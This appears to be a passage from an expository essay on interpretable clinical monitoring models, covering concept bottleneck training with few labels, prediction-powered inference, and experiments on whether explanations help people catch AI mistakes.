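A concept bottleneck model keeps a readable stage in the monitor itself, but it needs more labels. To record 18 features, such as shape and type of edge, for 1,318 images of breast masses, a radiologist must fill in about 24,000 entries. Ma and Gilhuijs (2026), in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, tried to reduce this work for breast masses, breast calcifications and lung nodules. Every training image had a diagnosis, but only some had concept labels.

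Their method uses prior knowledge in two ways. For images without concept labels, it compares the model's average predictions with the share of malignant or benign tumours expected to have each feature. If 60% of malignant masses should have spiky edges and the model predicts an average of 20%, training pushes the predictions up. The method also sets the initial weight of each concept in the diagnosis to

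log-odds of cancer with the feature − log-odds of cancer without it.

If 80% of masses with spiky edges are malignant, compared with 30% of those without, the initial weight is 1.39 − (−0.85) = 2.24. A random initial weight might be negative, so that spiky edges would count as evidence that a mass is benign. The model could then improve its diagnoses by learning to predict spiky edges when they are absent and no spiky edges when they are present, since there would be few concept labels to correct it.

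With concept labels for 10% of patients, the average AUC for recognising concepts rose from 0.62 to 0.74 for masses, from 0.65 to 0.79 for calcifications and from 0.60 to 0.64 for nodules. Averaged over labelling rates of 0%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the gains were 0.13 for masses, 0.14 for calcifications and 0.08 for nodules. Most of the gain in the two breast tasks, masses and calcifications, came from the initial weights.

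The method used more concept labels than "10%" suggests, because Ma and Gilhuijs calculated the expected shares from the concept labels of all the training patients. When they used general radiological knowledge instead, the method kept about three-quarters of the gain for the breast tasks and nearly all of it for nodules. A builder with few concept labels could therefore still benefit if doctors already understand the condition.

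Poor concept predictions can go unnoticed when the diagnosis is good. Across the low levels of annotation, the ordinary concept bottleneck model diagnosed breast masses with an AUC of 0.82, almost the same as the model with prior knowledge, although its AUC for the concepts was 0.59. A doctor who read those concepts as the reasons for a diagnosis would often be misled. Anyone who builds a model with a readable middle stage has to set aside some concept labels to test that stage, which adds to the cost.

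Wrong concept labels can do more damage than missing ones. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, randomly flipped concept labels for photographs of 200 bird species. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the accuracy of species recognition by 17 percentage points, and flipping 40% lowered it from 74% to 4%. On a second dataset, of animals, flipping 30% lowered accuracy by only 9 points.

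The damage was concentrated in about 23% of the bird concepts. With 40% of labels flipped, the model's accuracy on these fell to 40%, while it stayed near 99% on the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on recognition were all among the vulnerable 23%.

Random flips make positive labels least reliable when the concept is rare. If 2% of birds have an orange tail and 10% of labels are flipped, 1.8% of photographs are correctly labelled as showing an orange tail and 9.8% are wrongly labelled as showing one, so only about one positive label in six is right. Human errors are likely to differ, because the prevalence effect suggests that people would overlook an orange tail more often than they would imagine one. Their positive labels would then be fewer but more accurate.

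Correcting a model's predicted concepts doesn't fully repair it if it was trained on bad labels. When Park and colleagues replaced every predicted concept with the correct one, a model trained on clean labels recognised 99.8% of birds, but one trained with 40% of labels flipped recognised 53%. The second stage, which identifies the bird from the concepts, had learned the wrong weights.

### Correcting machine labels with a few expert labels

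A builder can also use cheap labels without trusting them. Suppose a company wants to estimate what share of its transcripts are positive. A language model has labelled 50,000 transcripts. An expert has labelled another 500, chosen at random, and the language model has labelled those too. Let Y be the expert's label and M the machine's, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Since Y = M + (Y − M) for every transcript,

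average Y = average M + average (Y − M).

The company can estimate the first average on the right from the 50,000 transcripts and the second from the 500. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this into a general method. With N machine labels and n expert labels, the estimate and its 95% interval are

(1/N) Σ Mᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yⱼ − Mⱼ) ± 1.96 √(var(M)/N + var(Y − M)/n).

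The second term removes the machine's bias, so the estimate is right on average no matter how poor the machine labels are. Better machine labels make the interval narrower, because Y − M then varies less.

Suppose the expert finds 100 positives among the 500 transcripts. The machine flags 95 of those and 20 of the negatives, or 115 in total, so the correction is (100 − 115)/500, or −3 percentage points. If the machine flags 24% of the 50,000, the estimate is 21%, give or take 2.0 points. The expert's labels alone would give 20%, give or take 3.5 points. The expert would have to label about 1,570 transcripts to match the precision of the combined estimate.

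*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies M by an adjustable weight in both averages, so that a builder can rely less on poor machine labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for the saving: the number of expert labels needed falls by about R² × 100%, where R² is the squared correlation between the machine and expert labels. For yes-or-no labels with base rate b, machine recall r and machine false-alarm rate f, this is

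R² = b(1 − b)(r − f)² / (q(1 − q)), where q = br + (1 − b)f

is the share of cases that the machine flags. In the example, b is 20%, r is 95% and f is 5%, so R² is 0.73 and the method saves about 73% of the expert labels.

At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, nearly all the flags from a machine with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate are false. They hardly help to predict the expert's labels (R² = 0.0008), so using them reduces the number of expert labels needed by less than 0.1%. If the false-alarm rate were also 1 in 100,000, the reduction would be 43%, but the expert would still need to label an enormous number of transcripts. The builder also has to estimate the best weight from the few expert labels, which adds error. *No Free Lunch*, a 2025 analysis, shows that with an estimated weight, the method beats expert labels alone only above a minimum sample size, and always does worse if the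 machine's labels are uncorrelated with the expert's.

The interval can also be misleadingly narrow. Suppose the machine flags 0.3% of the 50,000 transcripts but none of the expert's 500, and the expert finds no positives in those 500. Then Y − M is zero for all 500, and the formula gives 0.30%, plus or minus 0.05 percentage points. But by the rule of three, the machine could still be wrong about as many as 0.6% of transcripts, twice the share it flagged. The expert has seen no positives, so the correction contains no information about which kinds the machine misses.

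Sending an expert the cases that a model finds most uncertain should find positives faster, but letting a model guide the sampling can make confidence intervals for the event's rate less reliable. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested model-guided sampling on eight datasets, including one with 223 frauds among 142,404 card payments. The smallest set of labels covered 2.5% of payments, and a random sample of that size would include about 5.6 frauds on average. With random sampling, 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate 92% of the time, with or without machine predictions, compared with 63%, 65% and 82% for three methods that let a model guide the sampling.

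Wu and colleagues suspect that the trouble came partly from frauds that the model had confidently missed. It gave 39 of the 223 frauds a fraud probability below 1%, so guided sampling could easily pass over them. To correct for uneven sampling, the methods give more weight to cases that were less likely to be selected. Sampling one of the 39 would therefore raise the estimated fraud rate and widen the interval, while missing them all would leave the estimate too low and the interval too narrow. On the other seven datasets, the intervals were about as reliable as intended, and guided sampling often saved labels. When there are very few positives, a random sample is safer, even though the expert then spends most of their time labelling negatives.

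## Experiments with people who read a monitor's output

A monitor's flags usually go to a person, such as a nurse or an investigator, who decides what to do about each one. If that person can see why the monitor raised a flag, they may notice when the flag is wrong. A readable monitor would then be safer in use than a flexible one, even if it scored no better. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving people models that sometimes make mistakes and counting how often people accept the wrong output. *Show me the evidence* (2026) calls this over-reliance, and also uses the term for leaving a decision to an AI system when that is inappropriate.

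An experiment on whether explanations help people needs a group that sees the model's answers without explanations. Suppose people are right in 60% of cases when working alone, and in 80% when they see the answers and explanations of a model that is right in 90%. The whole gain could come from copying the model's answers. Explanations can also raise overall accuracy by making people copy more, including when the model is wrong, so the most important result is how people do on the cases the model gets wrong.

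### Similar past cases for reading an EEG

A prototype model classifies a new case by its similarity to a few stored examples. Barnett, Guo and colleagues built one that sorts EEGs into six categories, including seizures (*Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, 2022). They used the 50,697 segments on which Jing and colleagues had measured disagreement between experts.

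A neural network first turns a 50-second recording into a list of 1,275 numbers, f. Each of the model's 45 prototypes is a list p of the same length, and its similarity to the recording is

s = 64 × (f·p)/(‖f‖‖p‖).

The similarity is the cosine from the class-mean probe, multiplied by 64. Each prototype has a weight for every category, which starts at 1 for its own category and −1 for the others before training adjusts it. To score a category, the model multiplies each prototype's similarity by its weight for that category and adds the results. If a model had only two prototypes, one for seizure with a similarity of 50 and one for another category with a similarity of 20, the starting weights would give seizure a score of 50 − 20 = 30 and the other category a score of 20 − 50 = −30.

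During training, the model regularly replaces each prototype with the features of the most similar real recording that at least 20 experts have labelled. It can therefore show a clinician an actual EEG and how much the resemblance added to the score. Five prototypes represent each category, and 15 more represent patterns that fall between two categories. The model's average AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.89 for the black-box network that supplied its starting weights, so the readable last stage did not reduce accuracy. The model does not show what makes two recordings similar, and Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a clinician has to guess how much wave height or the distance between peaks counted.

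Eight people, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, classified 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the model's help and once without. None was an EEG expert. The help consisted of one prototype and a bar chart of the model's predictions. With it, their average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and individual gains ranged from 11 to 39 percentage points. The five who worked without help first gained 27 points on average, and the three who worked with it first gained 20, so practice may explain a little of the improvement but not most.

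The improvement is large, but nobody saw the bar chart without the prototype, so participants may have just read the answer off the chart. One said the probabilities were useful, and another said the AI had the most trouble finding comparable EEGs. Barnett and colleagues also chose recordings on which experts largely agreed and made the six categories equally common. Seizures were rarer in the full test data, where only about 25% of the recordings that the model flagged as seizures were seizures, averaged over all levels of recall. Clinicians using the model on a ward would therefore have many more wrong answers to catch.

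*Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype models in medical imaging, found only two studies that tested the explanations with people. In one, ten clinicians estimated the length of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days on their own and 15.7 days with a prototype model's predictions. Adding the model's explanations did not significantly reduce the error further. Ten clinicians are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the explanations, but the result makes it more likely that the predictions produced most of the improvement in the EEG study too.

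### Heat maps from sound and biased models

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians recognise a biased model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They were right 73% of the time without AI.

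The clinicians then saw six patients with a model's ratings. A random half also saw heat maps of the areas that most affected each rating. Some models were reasonably accurate, and others were deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. The table gives the change in accuracy from the 73% baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Ratings only | Ratings and heat map |
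|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps for the biased models highlighted only areas unrelated to the illness, such as bones, whose density reveals a patient's age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and ignore the ratings. According to Healthcare Dive, the heat maps made no statistically significant difference. Most of the harm came from clinicians diagnosing illnesses that patients didn't have, which would correspond to people accepting a monitor's false alarms.

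Rudin argued that an explanation would have made the "portable" shortcut in chest X-rays impossible to overlook. This experiment is evidence against that, at least for clinicians who see a few patients and have to diagnose each one. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall in accuracy with heat maps as evidence that transparency can be counterproductive, but accuracy fell by more without them. The experiment therefore shows that the heat maps gave little protection, not that they did harm.

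A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which heat maps also added little to an accurate model's predictions. The 35 neurosurgeons in the study read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

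Experience affects how people use explanations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. But *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments in which lay people who saw explanations were more likely to follow wrong advice, while experienced doctors resisted it better. Explanations may therefore be most useful to junior hospital staff when the model is right, but also make them the most likely to follow its wrong advice.

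### Seeing the whole of a small model

A heat map only partly explains a black box, so someone who favours transparent models might expect people to do better with a model they can read in full. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. They randomly gave each person a model with two or eight inputs, and either showed or hid its weights. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models predicted the same price for nearly every apartment. The two-input model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a constant.

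Participants practised on ten ordinary apartments and learned their true prices. They then estimated the prices of ten more ordinary apartments and two unusual ones. One of the unusual apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two extra bathrooms raised the model's prediction by $700,000, which is far too much for such a small apartment.

People who could read the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict, but they didn't follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where they would have done better to copy it exactly. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who didn't. The reported test statistics imply a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels, the difference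 was about 0.35. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without any model made smaller errors than those who had one, and people who saw the weights made larger errors than those who used a black box.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. Two more experiments support this. In one, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the other, some people saw a red message warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message moved their estimates away from the model's bad prediction by about a third of a standard deviation, and there was no longer a clear difference between readable and black-box models. Among people who didn't see the message, those shown the weights again did worse,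 by about 0.35 standard deviations.

A monitor's builder could provide such a warning with an anomaly detector, which needs no labelled positives. Asking staff for their own judgement first would also be cheap, although it would take time at every alarm on a busy ward. The participants were lay people estimating prices, so the results might differ for a neurologist reading a points score about seizures. But they show that people who can predict a model's output may not be able to tell when it is wrong.

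### Named concepts that a reader can correct

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two experiments with concept bottleneck models. In one, 363 people decided whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows. Everyone classified ten items, half from each class, without learning whether their answers were right. The models classified eight of the ten correctly.

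| Help | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction only | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Most of the gain came with the prediction alone. Showing the concepts added two to four points, but the overall difference between showing and hiding them was not significant in either experiment.

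The results on the models' mistakes were mixed. People who saw only the email model's prediction were right on 55% of the emails it misclassified, while those who also saw fixed concepts were right on 68%, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.047). Both groups must have scored about 87% on the emails the model got right, so the concepts helped only with its mistakes.

With sparrows, no group was significantly better than another at catching the model's mistakes. The overall figures imply that, of the birds the model got wrong, people without help classified roughly 69% correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the prediction, 50% for those who also saw fixed concepts and 60% for those who could change the concepts. Rounding could shift most of these estimates by a few points, but the concepts probably didn't fully offset the harm of seeing a wrong prediction. Bogani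 and colleagues recommend concepts that are easy to recognise, but the only significant improvement in catching mistakes came with the email concepts, which were vaguer. Two annotators initially agreed on the email concepts 74% of the time, compared with 90% for the sparrow concepts.

People who could change the concepts did so by clicking on them, which updated the prediction. In the sparrow experiment, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model had detected wrongly and 5% of those it had right. At these rates, if one of a bird's six concepts was wrong, people would on average have corrected 0.33 errors and introduced 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 new ones, although some of these changes may have been attempts to see how the model worked. About a third of people never changed a concept in either experiment. When Bogani and colleagues left them out, accuracy on sparrows rose to 86%, significantly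 above the 79% for the prediction alone. Those who remained may have been more motivated, but leaving out people who never changed a concept made no comparable difference in the email experiment.

These findings matter for tests that replace people with simulated users. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a benchmark of fictional robots in which every body part is a known concept. They measure a concept model's value as its accuracy after corrections minus a black box's accuracy. Such a benchmark can show which models would benefit from corrections, but it will overstate the benefit if its simulated users correct every error and real users correct only a third.

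The way Bogani and colleagues trained the sparrow model may be as useful to a builder with few positives as their experiment. They trained the concept detectors on 28,470 concept labels, all from photographs of other species, and used only 51 labelled photographs for the step from concepts to species. A builder can train concept detectors on common cases and save the rare positives for the final step, as long as the same concepts appear in both.

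### Which aids a reader can check against the case

These experiments gave readers four kinds of help, which differ in what they let a reader verify.

| Aid | What a reader can check | Effect on the model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights of a small model | Whether the arithmetic is right and the weights are plausible in general | Readers corrected unusual cases less |
| Heat map | Whether the highlighted area is relevant | No significant protection from a biased model |
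| Similar past case | Whether the two cases look alike | Not measured separately |
| Named concepts | Whether each concept is present in this case | Better with emails, no clear effect with sparrows |

A reader can check whether a named concept is present in a case without already knowing the answer. For example, a reader can look at a sparrow to see whether its chest is striped, and a trained reader can look for the EEG patterns in a 2HELPS2B score. By contrast, a price of $350,000 per bathroom applies to apartments in general. Checking the sum shows that the prediction follows from the weights, but not whether the weights suit this apartment.

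Heat maps and examples of similar cases also relate to the case in front of the reader, but neither shows what the model detected in it. Two EEGs, for example, can look alike in ways unrelated to seizures. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites a 2024 study in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with ones based on prototypes. This fits the idea that specific claims are easier to check, though the evidence is still limited.

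A reader who checks all six concepts can still miss a wrong prediction, because the model may give correct concepts the wrong weights or the decisive feature may not be on the list. Mistakes in the concepts can also make people reject a correct prediction. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, people who saw fixed concepts seemed less likely to follow correct predictions when more of the concepts were wrong. This didn't happen when people could change the concepts.

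### Little practice and little feedback

In all these experiments, positives or model mistakes were common. Half of the emails were fraudulent, and a sixth of the EEGs in Barnett and colleagues' test showed seizures. In the earlier calculation, where the base rate is 1 in 100,000, only about 1 in 1,100 of the monitor's alarms is real. Someone who reviews 100 of those alarms a day sees a real one about every 11 working days, and could dismiss them all and be right 99.9% of the time. The prevalence effect suggests that this person will start to miss the real ones, and none of these experiments tested whether explanations prevent that.

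Investigators also get one-sided feedback. If an investigator accepts an alarm, further work usually shows whether it was real. If the investigator dismisses a real alarm, nobody may find out unless visible harm follows. Similarly, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed participants the true prices of ten ordinary apartments, from which the participants learned that the model was useful but learned nothing about the layouts on which it failed.

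Working with a model may not give people much practice either. All seven participants who answered a survey in Barnett and colleagues' study felt that the round with AI had improved their ability to identify EEG patterns. Yet the three participants who had this round first scored an average of 49% on their own two weeks later, hardly more than the 46% for the five who had not yet used the model. With so few people, the three-point gap could easily be chance. Researchers should test skills directly instead of asking people how they feel about an aid.

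Experiments with realistic base rates would be expensive. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting that an explanation raises the share of real alarms that readers accept from 80% to 90%. With independent judgements, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1)/0.1² = 196

real alarms. If one alarm in 100 is real, that means about 20,000 alarms per group, or more than 300 hours of reading at one minute each. Researchers can avoid this by making positives common, but they then remove the conditions under which readers are most likely to become careless.

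### Checking one alarm and auditing a model

Someone who checks an alarm wants to know whether this patient or transcript is positive, and often has little time. Participants in Barnett and colleagues' study took an average of 32 seconds per recording with the model's help. Someone who audits a model before use wants to know which kinds of case it will get wrong, and can take days, compare hundreds of outputs and ask other specialists. A flaw that the auditor misses can affect every later case of the same kind, while a mistake in checking an alarm affects one case.

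These experiments mostly tested how well people check single cases, so their disappointing results don't show that audits are useless. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the apartment with three bathrooms. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the weights helped the researchers anticipate the mistake, even though it made participants worse at correcting a prediction. Caruana and colleagues also discovered the asthma rule by auditing a model.

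Jabbour and colleagues' biased models had the kind of planted flaw that a test of auditing needs, but the clinicians saw only a few cases and were asked to diagnose patients, not judge the model. An auditor could compare 50 heat maps side by side. If the auditor had an independent 10% chance of noticing the highlighted bones on each map, the chance of noticing them at least once would be 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. But an auditor who doesn't understand what the maps mean could miss the problem on all 50.

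An auditor can also run checks that need no labelled positives. *Deep Prototype Learning* recommends removing the region a model highlights and checking whether the similarity to the prototype falls, and removing a prototype and checking whether the prediction changes. These checks don't show whether clinicians make better decisions, because an explanation can describe the model's calculation accurately without helping anyone.

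To measure the value of an audit, researchers could plant false rules in some models and leave others sound. They could give some auditors the weights, concepts or heat maps, and others only test results from a handful of positives. They would then measure what share of the false rules each group found and what share of the sound rules it rejected. None of the experiments described here measured these two rates, so the engineer's rates in the earlier factory example had to be invented.
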